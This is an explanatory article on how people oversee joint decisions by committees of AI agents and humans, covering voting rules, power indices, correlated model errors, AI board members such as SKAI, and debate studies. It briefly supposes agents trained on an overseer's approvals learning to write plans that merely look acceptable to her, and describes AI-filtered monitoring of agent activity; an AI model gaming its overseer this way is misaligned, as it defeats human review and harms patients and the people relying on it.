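# Human oversight of joint decisions made by committees of AI agents and people

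## What is a mixed committee of AI agents and people, and where do such committees exist?

A mixed committee is a group of AI agents and at least one person that makes a joint decision. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can take several steps towards a goal and exchange messages with others. In a hospital, one agent might search a patient's records while another checks a proposed dose and a third looks for reasons to refuse the treatment. The person may be one of several voters or the only member with the authority to approve the decision. The overseer is the person whose job is to check the committee's decision and who can change or stop it.

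Most mixed committees of AI agents and people are modelled on human committees, such as company boards and hospital tumour boards. On a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Researchers are now building panels of AI agents on the same pattern, some with one agent for each specialty. Most writing on AI oversight considers the simpler case of one official checking one machine, but a position paper on public services, *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, argues that hierarchical teams often make the high-stakes decisions in fields such as benefits and child welfare. When a team includes several AI agents, the overseer has to check the outcome of a deliberation, in which members exchange reasons and may change their opinions before the decision.

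A signature on the committee's decision does not prove that anyone checked it. Review is meaningful only when the reviewer is a person with the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different verdict. For example, a physician who has enough time and all the scans still cannot meaningfully review a treatment plan if only the head of department may refuse it. The reviewer doesn't have to disagree often, since a good committee gives her few reasons to object, but she must be able to find a reason if there is one.

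### From the case file to execution

Suppose four AI agents and one physician must accept or reject a risky treatment plan. A good plan would help the patient, and a bad one would harm her. Each agent judges 80% of good plans and 80% of bad plans correctly, and the physician judges 75% of each correctly. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Accepting a bad plan is called a false acceptance, and rejecting a good one is called a false rejection.

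Over 100 plans, each agent misjudges about 20 and the physician about 25. She is therefore the least accurate member of the group, yet she oversees it. Real overseers may increasingly find themselves in this awkward position as AI systems improve. She can still make the committee better if she misjudges different plans from the agents and if the procedure lets her judgement affect the verdict, which depends on the stage at which she takes part.

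The decision starts with the case file, which holds the scans, laboratory values, patient's history and plan. If the file omits the patient's kidney disease, five careful members can agree on a dangerous dose. The physician can intervene at this stage by choosing what goes into the file, or by examining the patient and comparing her findings with what the agents received. If an agent compiled the file, she relies on its selection unless she checks the original records.

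The private opinions come next. The physician can join at this stage by recording a blind judgement, which is an opinion written down before its author has seen anyone else's. She cannot do this later, because once she has read the agents' four verdicts, no one can recover what she would have thought without them.

During the discussion, a human member can ask questions, correct a fact or ask an agent to argue the opposite case. But agents can exchange dozens of messages in the time she takes to read a few, so many designs will offer her a summary. Whoever writes that summary, often another agent, then decides which objections she hears about.

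The members then vote, and a decision rule, such as majority, unanimity or veto, combines their opinions into one verdict. The physician may have anything from one vote in five to a veto over the other four members. Human approval is a further step, in which she confirms the verdict, changes it, sends it back or stops it. If she voted, she is checking a decision that she helped to make. A hospital could give the approval to a second physician, but this would add another salary and some delay.

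The last stage is execution, when a nurse gives the first dose or a surgeon operates. A person can still intervene, but how much that helps depends on what she can undo. For example, a hospital can stop a course of chemotherapy after the first cycle but can't put back an organ that a surgeon has removed.

Human oversight can mean two different jobs. An overseer may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, which limits the committee to her pace. Or she may monitor many decisions, most of which take effect without her, and step in when something looks wrong. A physician who spends ten minutes on each treatment plan can approve 48 in an eight-hour day. If the committee produces 480, she can spend one minute on each, or study one in ten and let the others pass. When she only monitors, most patients receive a treatment that no person has examined carefully.

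### Who decides if the person does nothing?

Three arrangements are easy to confuse because each puts AI agents and people into the same process. In a voting committee, AI agents and people each cast a vote, and a decision rule combines the votes into a result. The physician in the example has one vote in five and can be outvoted. In an advisory panel, the four agents deliberate among themselves and give her a recommendation, but she alone decides. She holds all the formal power, and the agents have only as much influence as she allows them, knowingly or not. Under decision by default, the agents' verdict takes effect unless she objects before a deadline.

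These arrangements differ in what happens when the physician is called away and does nothing. The voting committee can still decide with the remaining four votes, if its rules allow it to act without her. With the advisory panel, nobody receives treatment until a person signs. Under decision by default, the plan goes ahead, and the log looks the same whether she studied the case and agreed or never opened it.

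Formal titles are a poor guide to which arrangement is in force. In 2014, the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a seat on its board, with full voting power on investment decisions. In practice, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, the algorithm worked as a faster data analyst whose recommendations the human directors weighed, so its role was advisory. Conversely, an approver with far more cases than she can read will tend to pass those she has no time to question, and her approval in effect becomes a decision by default.

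### SKAI and other AI systems on boards

The most prominent voting committee of AI and people is the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which controls assets worth around 40% of the country's GDP according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests* (2026). In October 2025 the fund presented SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, as a digital independent board member with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs in a closed network on a domestic supercomputer, as the fund explained in Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). Its material includes regulations and the board's own decisions since 2008. Its vote extends to strategic, financial and governance matters, as Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

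Samruk-Kazyna's board reverses the medical example, with one AI system, SKAI, among seven people. The fund's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, lists all eight and dates SKAI's membership from 26 September 2025. It counts four independent directors, all human, although the fund's announcement had called SKAI independent too. There are other reasons to doubt that SKAI is independent. INSEAD Knowledge reported that one board chair, interviewed by researchers at the business school INSEAD, asked how an AI could make a board more independent of management if it had learned only from management's data. SKAI also draws on 17 years of the board's decisions, so it may well reproduce the board's habits.

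There is little public evidence on SKAI's votes. At its first meeting, in October 2025, the system presented procurement figures, including a 75% rise in purchases from domestic producers. The government's account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), mentions SKAI's right to vote but does not mention any vote. The most specific information comes from Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, who spoke at a government briefing in January 2026. He said SKAI had by then taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, as BAQ.KZ reported in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). It gave a written or spoken conclusion on each item and voted based on that conclusion. According to Ospanov, it voted in favour of practically all the items, as did the other members.

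That makes between 18 and 42 votes, nearly all for the proposal. Ospanov did not name the exceptions or say whether SKAI ever voted differently from all the other members. The most important missing detail is whether the system fixed its vote before it had the other members' opinions. Near-uniform approval is equally consistent with a system that judges well and received sound proposals, and with one that approves whatever it is given. Under a majority rule, an eighth vote also changes nothing when all seven people are in favour. The fund reported 21 meetings and 79 matters for all of 2025, without a breakdown of votes.

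SKAI's seat is in some doubt because Kazakhstan's financial regulator takes the view that only a natural person can be a director, as TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026). The fund's website still listed SKAI in August 2026, on a page also titled *Board of Directors*. According to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, on 1 December the fund received a new chief executive, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and called for a package of reforms within a month.

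Other companies have let an AI system take part in board meetings without a vote. In 2024 International Holding Company, of the United Arab Emirates, appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a board observer. It analyses discussions as they happen, and the minutes record its contributions.

A more detailed case comes from Brandon Hutcheson, a technology consultant, who presented it as his own case study in IoD New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026). A family-owned European company, almost 200 years old, had to decide on a €140 million plan to automate its two largest plants. For six months the AI system only read and listened, with access even to the directors' private notes. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts they did not voice. The system then attended meetings, where it made no recommendations but showed the board who was speaking,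 how often anyone challenged a claim and how fast agreement formed. Within four meetings, the two most talkative directors fell from nearly two-thirds of the speaking time to well under half. Time to consensus on contested items roughly doubled.

A director from the family's third generation also noticed that the system had not accounted for what the plant meant to its town, where the company was the largest employer, and the board changed the rollout. The evidence is one consultant's account of one unnamed company, and directors may behave better simply because they know a machine is timing them. Still, the case comes from a real boardroom with money at stake, and it shows an AI system slowing down people's agreement.

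### One AI board against six human boards

Researchers at INSEAD and at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania took a different approach and removed the people altogether. They gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and to one board made up entirely of AI chatbots. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, sets out the procedure. All the boards had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting, from which the researchers kept a transcript. The human boards assessed themselves afterwards, and independent human experts and AI assessors rated all seven. The AI board was a multi-agent simulation with a structured memory, in which the agents followed ordinary board protocol and interacted without human direction, according to the research summary *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

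The assessors used eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how readily a company could implement the decision
- collective learning
- participation of the directors
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- performance of the chair

The AI board did better on almost all of them. Both groups of assessors found that the human boards kept discussing the options without settling on a clear strategy, while the AI board reached definite resolutions with next steps. The human directors made little use of the papers sent out beforehand, whereas the chatbots cited figures from them and reconciled discrepancies as they went. The AI board did worse at the informal and interpersonal side of governance, such as building trust.

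One AI board is a very small sample. If human and AI boards were equally good and the ranking came down to luck, the AI board would finish first of seven one time in seven. Success on several criteria is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same assessors judged the same meeting, and a board that impresses them on one criterion will probably impress them on the others. A very wide margin would be more persuasive than a first place, but a single meeting cannot show how much the result would vary with another business case, another language model or a second run of the same agents.

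A business case of this sort has no answer key, so the assessors rated the discussion and the resolutions, and a resolution can be wrong even if it is clear and practical. Language models are also good at writing the orderly, well-referenced prose that scores well on several of the criteria. AI assessors might favour text that resembles their own, although the human experts reached the same judgement on decision quality. The experiment does show that chatbots can carry a board meeting from agenda to resolution, and that experts can prefer the result to the work of experienced executives.

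The AI board provides evidence only about AI agents, because no person sat on it or had to approve its resolutions. Valery Yakubovich, who led the work at Wharton, does not expect such systems to be free of major mistakes any time soon. He told Stern that one error can escalate exponentially, and that the difficulty is knowing where to put people so that they catch it.

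## How much power does the person have under each decision rule?

A person who notices an error can prevent it only if the decision rule gives her disagreement some effect. The committee of four AI agents and one physician shows how much the rules differ. As before, each agent judges 80% of plans correctly and the physician 75%. For now, we assume that their errors are independent.

### Which errors can the physician prevent?

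Under simple majority, the committee accepts a plan when at least three of its five members approve. This is an example of a threshold rule, which passes a proposal when at least k of n members approve it. The physician can help prevent a false acceptance or a false rejection only if at least two agents vote the same way she does.

Unanimity raises the threshold to five out of five. The physician can stop every bad plan that she recognises. But each agent can stop a plan too, so one mistaken agent is enough to deny the patient a good treatment. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) describe this trade-off for AI, where unanimity reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and permissive rules do the opposite.

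Under a human veto, no plan passes without the physician's approval, but in this example at least two agents must also approve. She can stop any bad plan she recognises, but she cannot get a good plan passed if three agents have rejected it.

In an advisory panel, the physician has the final say. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which a person either accepts the machine's answer or replaces it with her own. Unlike a veto, this rule lets the physician substitute her own answer, so she can prevent both kinds of error but can also commit either one on her own. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends this arrangement for high-risk operations such as controlling surgical robots.

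The last rule is decision by default. Suppose a plan goes ahead when at least two agents approve and the physician does not object. The results are the same as under her veto if she studies every file, but the agents decide alone if she studies none. A hospital could also let her overturn the agents' rejections. She would then have the final say, and her silence would count as agreement.

| Decision rule | False acceptances per 100 bad plans | False rejections per 100 good plans |
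|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Unanimity | 0.04 | 69.3 |
| Physician's veto, with two agents' approval | 4.5 | 27.0 |
| Physician's final say, if she ignores the agents | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Agents decide, if the physician never objects | 18.1 | 2.7 |

The physician's veto changes the result of a simple majority vote only when at least three agents approve a plan and she refuses it, and in those cases the agents are usually right. Compared with majority voting, her veto stops about two more bad plans in every 100 but blocks about 20 more good ones. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, so a hospital may still want the veto if a bad operation is far more harmful than a missed one.

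### How often does her vote change the verdict?

A member is pivotal if changing her vote would change the verdict, given how the others voted. Under simple majority, the physician is pivotal only when two agents approve and two refuse, because three agents who agree already form a majority.

An even split requires two agents to be right and two to be wrong. There are six ways to choose the two who are right, and each has a probability of 0.8² × 0.2². The physician is therefore pivotal in 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 15.4% of cases. In the other 84.6%, the committee reaches the same verdict whatever she does. Her own accuracy does not affect how often she is pivotal, so a better physician would be right in more of the pivotal cases but would not have more of them.

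Real AI agents probably split less often than this, because they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated an error correlation of about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, four agents with 80% accuracy and that correlation would split evenly in about 10.8% of cases. All the votes came from AI agents, so the data doesn't include committees with a person on them.

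Deliberation can reduce the share further. If the agents always settle on one answer before the vote, they vote four to nil and the physician is never pivotal. She might not notice, because she often reaches the same view as the agents. If they are right 80% of the time, she would still be on the winning side in 65% of cases. Kaniovski and Leech (2007), in *A Behavioural Power Index*, reject winning as a measure of power because it does not separate power from luck.

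When the agents tend to agree, a person keeps much more of their power with a veto than with a vote. Even if the agents always agree, a physician with a veto is pivotal whenever the agents approve a plan, which in this example happens for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones.

### What does the Banzhaf measure show?

The most common way to compare members' power is the Banzhaf measure, also called the Penrose-Banzhaf index. It is the share of all possible vote patterns in which a member is pivotal. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, traces it to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and to John Banzhaf, who reinvented it in 1965. The four agents can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the physician's score is the number of those patterns in which her vote would change the verdict, divided by 16.

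| Agents who approve | Vote patterns | Share of good plans | Share of bad plans | Rules under which the physician is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 41.0% | Final say |
| 1 | 4 | 2.6% | 41.0% | Final say |
| 2 | 6 | 15.4% | 15.4% | Majority, veto, final say |
| 3 | 4 | 41.0% | 2.6% | Veto, final say |
| 4 | 1 | 41.0% | 0.2% | Unanimity, veto, final say |

Under simple majority, the physician and each of the four agents score 6/16 because their votes count equally. If the physician has a veto, she is pivotal whenever at least two agents approve, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 patterns, so she scores 11/16. An agent is then pivotal only if the physician and exactly one of the other three agents approve, which gives 3/16. If the physician has the final say, she scores 16/16 and the agents score 0.

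The measure treats all 16 patterns of agent votes as equally likely, as if each agent tossed a coin. Even splits therefore make up 37.5% of the patterns, but they occur in only 15.4% of cases when the agents are independent and each is 80% accurate. Agents who look at the same file and know something about medicine will mostly agree, and under majority rule the person's vote matters least when the agents agree.

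Human voters also violate the coin-toss assumption. Kaniovski and Leech studied 2,209 decisions by three line-ups of the nine-member US Supreme Court. Under the assumption, each justice would be pivotal in 27.3% of decisions, which is the Banzhaf figure. But unanimous votes were the most common outcome overall, and the average correlation between two justices' votes ranged from 0.39 to 0.67. Calculated from the real voting patterns, no justice's power was higher than the Banzhaf figure. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, also rejected the assumption using data from American and European elections.

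The mistake can be large when a committee gives its human member extra votes. Suppose the physician has three votes and each of four agents has one, so that a plan needs four votes out of seven. She is pivotal unless the agents are unanimous, so her Banzhaf score is 14/16. But if the agents always agree, their four votes outweigh her three and she is never pivotal. Extra votes don't change this until she has at least as many as all the agents together.

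Another problem is that the measure combines the power to stop a plan with the power to push one through. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) prove in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* that each always makes up half of a member's score. The measure also fails four of the five conditions that they consider reasonable for members with a veto.

To illustrate the difficulty, the physician's veto could be replaced with a rule that passes a plan if she approves it or if at least three agents do. She could then get any good plan passed, but she could not stop a bad plan that three agents support. Her Banzhaf score would still be 11/16, but the two error rates would be reversed, with 27.0 false acceptances per 100 bad plans and 4.5 false rejections per 100 good ones.

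One remedy is to count approvals and rejections separately, as the sociologist James Coleman did in a variant that Napel mentions. Across all 32 patterns of the five members' votes, the veto rule produces 11 approvals and 21 rejections. The physician could have reversed all 11 approvals. She could also have reversed the 11 rejections that she caused by refusing, but she can't change the outcome when she approves the plan and the committee still rejects it.

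The Banzhaf measure is still useful for comparing rules before anyone knows who the members will be or how they'll vote. *Voting in the European Union* describes it as a measure of potential rather than actual power. A hospital that has already chosen its agents can get a better measure of the physician's power by recording how the agents vote on past cases and counting how often the physician's vote would have changed the outcome.

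### Formal power and actual influence

If an overseer with the final say always follows the panel's recommendation, every patient receives the treatment the agents would have chosen without her.

The standard economic account of how this happens between people is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she only sometimes learns what the options are worth, and how often depends on her effort. If she knows, she chooses for herself; otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because an alternative picked in ignorance would probably be worse. Overload and urgency leave her uninformed more often and so shift real authority to the subordinate. A physician who can study only one plan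 in ten has formal authority over all of them but real authority over at most that tenth.

The model also shows that an overseer who approves everything may be acting sensibly. If she has not read the file and the panel is more accurate than she is, her best choice is to follow the panel. But a hospital that relies on her as a safeguard then has no safeguard in the cases she hasn't read.

A person who approves every proposal can still have real influence. A forum post, *rubber stamp errors*, distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the proposer really decides, from a powerful one, where the proposer never proposes anything the approver would refuse. For example, a junior doctor who knows that the head of department rejects experimental surgery may stop suggesting it. The head then approves everything, but her right to object has changed which treatments patients receive.

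It is less obvious how this would work with AI agents. They would need some way to take her likely refusal into account when making proposals, such as instructions that list what she will not accept, or training on her past decisions. But agents trained on her approvals could learn to write plans that look acceptable to her instead of plans that are good for the patient.

An approver who accepts every proposal may have real power or none, and the approval log would look the same either way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies test this directly by inserting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers override. An approver who catches the flawed proposals is clearly able to refuse. Finding out whether her right to refuse also improves the proposals would require comparing them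 with what the agents propose when nobody can object.

Formal power may also affect how much effort a person makes. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, presents a theoretical model of an organisation that wants a person to study the options. The organisation has a reason to let her decide even when an AI system would choose more in line with its interests, because having the authority motivates her to learn. By this reasoning, if a hospital reduces the physician to one vote in five, she might also study cases less carefully. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that she has time to study them.

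### Who sets the agenda, the options and the default?

A vote or a veto gives a person power only over the question that reaches the committee. Suppose the physician believes that a drug would help the patient most, surgery somewhat less, and no treatment least. The agents propose only surgery. If her veto would leave the patient untreated, she will approve the surgery. She is pivotal and judges correctly, but the patient still does not get the drug. Whoever chose the options affected the outcome more than she did.

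*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about research teams, where a member who controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others see can shape a decision even without the right to approve it.

In *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a mixed committee of AI agents and people chose the leading scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the leading questions for 2026. For each list, six language models wrote 100 candidates each and then voted to cut the 600 down to 100. People joined only after this cut. Thirty people at graduate-student level and 70 AI agents, with equal votes, reduced the 100 to 30. Ten professors and 30 AI agents then reduced the 30 to ten, with each professor's vote worth seven times an agent's.

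The professors held 70% of the voting weight in the final round, but their control was limited because they could choose only from 30 candidates, all written by language models and screened in an earlier round where AI agents cast most of the votes. In that earlier round, a candidate supported by all 70 agents and no people would have beaten one supported by all 30 people and no agents. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-5, so their votes were hardly independent.

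The professors and the agents disagreed about which questions mattered. Among the questions about AI, seven of the ten professors voted for one on common standards for evaluating AI systems, and none of the 30 agents did. Because the professors' votes carried extra weight, that question received 49 points, more than the agents together could have given any candidate. The weighting could protect a human preference at that stage only because a language model had happened to write the question. Since there is no correct list of important questions, the experiment cannot show whether the professors or the agents chose better.

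AI systems can also decide which cases a person sees. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week, and that people review about 50 of them after AI systems filter and summarise the records. Even a reviewer who judges all 50 correctly has no influence over a harmful action that the filter left out.

People can also keep control of the agenda while leaving most of the work to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish setting the direction of research from authorising major steps such as releasing a model. They describe an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. On a treatment committee, a physician could play a similar role by specifying the aims and the options worth considering before the agents begin.

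The default when the person doesn't respond can matter as much as the rule itself. Suppose the physician has time to examine a random half of the files. If a plan needs her approval, the unexamined half lapse, and the committee makes 2.3 false acceptances per 100 bad plans and 63.5 false rejections per 100 good ones. If plans go ahead unless she objects, the figures are 11.3 and 14.9. Her judgement and her right to stop a plan are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what happens to the plans she doesn't examine.

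A default becomes harder to overturn when several people must agree to object. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain control when their superiors can intervene only by unanimous agreement. Suppose two physicians review plans that the agents have approved. Each physician judges both good and bad plans correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both must object, they stop 56% of the bad plans and 6% of the good ones. If either can object alone, they stop 94% of the bad plans, but also 44% of the good ones.

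## Do several AI agents judge better than one?

A hospital that puts several AI agents on a treatment committee hopes that they will catch each other's mistakes. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which covers votes between a right and a wrong answer. If the members are equally accurate, are right more than half the time, and make errors independently, a majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows.

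Suppose five AI agents each judge 80% of treatment plans correctly and make their errors independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens 94.2% of the time. With nine such agents, the majority is right 98.0% of the time. But if each of five agents is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 31.7% of the time.

Errors are independent if one agent misjudging a plan doesn't change the probability that another agent misjudges it too. This condition is hard for AI agents to meet because they have usually learned from much of the same text and are reading the same case file.

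### How much do shared errors cost?

Li and Hai measured error correlations among 28 language models by asking them to approve or reject 400 factual claims, 400 solutions to maths problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Half of the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the programs contained a small change that made them fail a test.

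Asking the same model several times added almost nothing. The median error correlation between repeated samples of one model was 1.00, so the samples were nearly copies, compared with a correlation of 0.6 between models from different families. But Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs, so a hospital can't assume that buying from several suppliers will provide independent opinions.

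Their mathematical model explains why more agents don't solve the problem. Each agent's judgement of a case has a shared part and a private part. A blurred scan might mislead every agent, for example, while a slip in arithmetic affects only one. As the committee grows, the private errors cancel out but the shared ones remain. If each agent has accuracy p and the correlation is ρ, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

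Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. Dividing this by √0.6, or 0.775, gives 1.087, and 13.9% of the curve lies below −1.087. An unlimited number of agents would therefore still be wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

Most of that modest gain comes from the first few agents. In the same model, five agents with a correlation of 0.6 are wrong 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.8% for five independent agents. The pattern is similar in Li and Hai's real votes. Going from 3 AI models to 25 reduced losses from wrong decisions by about a fifth in fact checking, but slightly increased them in mathematics, where many of the smaller models performed close to chance.

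The problem can also be expressed as the number of independent voters a panel is worth. For n members whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives this number as n / (1 + (n − 1)r). This r compares the errors themselves, while Li and Hai's ρ describes the tendencies behind them. For agents with 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost the same figure with other models and another task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

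All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel on all three datasets, although a hospital would have to know in advance which model was best.

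More accurate models can have even more errors in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent voters.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong models were barely correlated with those of much weaker ones (0.07). Adding five weak models to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent voters instead of 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate. This supports keeping a less accurate physician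 on the committee, although the study tested only AI models and did not measure how much a physician's errors differ from those of the models.

### How many approvals should the committee require?

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how common bad plans are. Li and Hai combine the two in a single number, κ, which is the number of bad plans per good plan multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. If good and bad plans are equally common and a bad operation does ten times as much harm as missing a good one, κ is 10. If the harms stay the same but there is only one bad plan for every ten good ones, κ is 1.

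The committee should accept a plan when its votes are at least κ times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. With five independent agents of 80% accuracy, a good plan gets exactly four approvals 41.0% of the time and a bad plan 0.64% of the time, so that vote is 64 times as likely for a good plan. The table compares this case with one where the correlation is 0.6, using Li and Hai's model.

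| Approvals out of five | Evidence for a good plan, independent agents | Evidence for a good plan, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

If κ is 10, four approvals from independent agents are enough, but correlated agents must all approve. If κ is 20, even unanimous approval by correlated agents is too weak to justify the operation. The hospital would then need evidence from outside the panel, such as another test or an examination by a physician.

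Unanimity can be weaker evidence than a split vote when agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad plans than on good ones. In an extreme case, nine agents each judge 75% of good plans and 75% of bad plans correctly. They judge good plans independently, but a shared blind spot makes all nine approve the same quarter of bad plans and reject the rest. All nine then approve 7.5% of good plans and 25% of bad ones, so unanimous approval makes a plan more likely to be bad. Exactly eight approve 22.5% of good plans and no bad ones.

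Li and Hai show that the effect doesn't require such an extreme case. In one of their examples, the correlations are merely unequal, yet nine approvals out of nine are weaker evidence than eight. The correlations they measured were nearly the same on average, at 0.58 for good proposals and 0.60 for bad ones, so this is probably not a problem for most panels. But the difference varied between pairs of models, so a hospital would have to check its own agents on past cases with known answers.

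Choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is can reduce losses. Li and Hai set thresholds using half of their items and tested them on the other half, with κ from 0.25 to 4. The chosen thresholds reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for how serious each kind of error is, and the rest came from allowing for correlated errors. A hospital could get most of the benefit just by deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

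### What can discussion add to a vote?

A vote combines the opinions that members already have, but a discussion can give them new information. In one recorded tumour board, doctors considered irradiating a patient's prostate area again. They dropped the idea after the radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 gray. If the other doctors didn't know this, a vote without discussion could easily have gone the wrong way.

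AI agents are not yet reliable at this kind of exchange. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two or three agents different parts of the information needed to plan a menu or allocate tasks, then compared the result with that of a single agent that had all the information. The best possible decision scored 100, and an impossible plan scored zero.

When the information was numerical, two GPT-5.1 agents planning a menu scored 95.6, almost as much as the single agent's 96.7. When it included verbal descriptions of the guests' preferences, the pair scored 56.0 and the single agent 90.7, and 40% of the pair's attempts produced no valid menu. Discussion sometimes helped weaker models, perhaps because it gave them a chance to notice errors. For example, GPT-4.1-mini scored 49.7 at allocating tasks through discussion but 40.5 when one agent had all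 the information. These results suggest that a hospital should usually give one capable agent the complete file if it can.

The case for discussion is weaker when all the agents have the same information. In a typical AI debate, several agents answer a question and then discuss it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effects of these two steps and found that most of the improvement came from having several answers to vote on. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote without any discussion raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%.

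Discussion also makes agents' errors more alike. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents either debated for twelve rounds or reconsidered their answers alone. The debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 for the agents that reconsidered alone. Debate was clearly more accurate than reconsidering alone for a Llama model, but the results for two other models were inconclusive. Even when debate improves the answer, three matching opinions after a debate tell an overseer little more than one opinion would.

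*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much more negative result. Five small language models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the simplest arrangement, the larger model GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the most elaborate one, an agent defended each draft in a structured debate, and then GPT-4o chose the winner. The simplest arrangement won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%. Two other procedures, in which a smaller model ranked or scored the drafts, each won less than 4% of the time.

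The size of the gap is hard to trust because GPT-4o also graded the final answers and may have favored drafts it had already picked. A second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with it on only 68.4% of the comparisons. The models were small and are now old, and Kaushal and Singh acknowledge that stronger ones might benefit more from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also identifies model strength as a limit. Still, the experiment shows why a hospital should compare any discussion with the cheaper option of choosing among independent answers.

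*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found the opposite. Small groups of agents each discussed a question and agreed on an estimate. In every study the paper reports, combining these group estimates was more accurate than combining a much larger number of independent estimates from the same models. Each group consisted of three different models, so the same gain should not be expected from three copies of one model. The agents in *Debate or Vote* were copies, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers, since copies have little new information to offer each other.

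### Why do some groups agree too easily and others not at all?

Discussion can correct an error only if someone voices the right answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains the conflicting results by how accurate an agent is alone and how often it keeps its disagreement to itself. Depending on these two factors, discussion can improve on a majority vote, make no difference, or do harm. The benefit shrinks as agents withhold more dissent.

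Agents seem most likely to go along with a group when their independent judgement is most needed. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured conformity, which means changing one's judgement towards that of a group, in twelve models on nine tasks. The six models that were best at the tasks conformed 10.4% of the time, well below the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch found in his 1951 experiments, where people faced a unanimous group that gave wrong answers. But each model conformed more on the tasks it found harder. Agents on a treatment committee might therefore keep to their own judgement on routine cases but follow each other on difficult ones.

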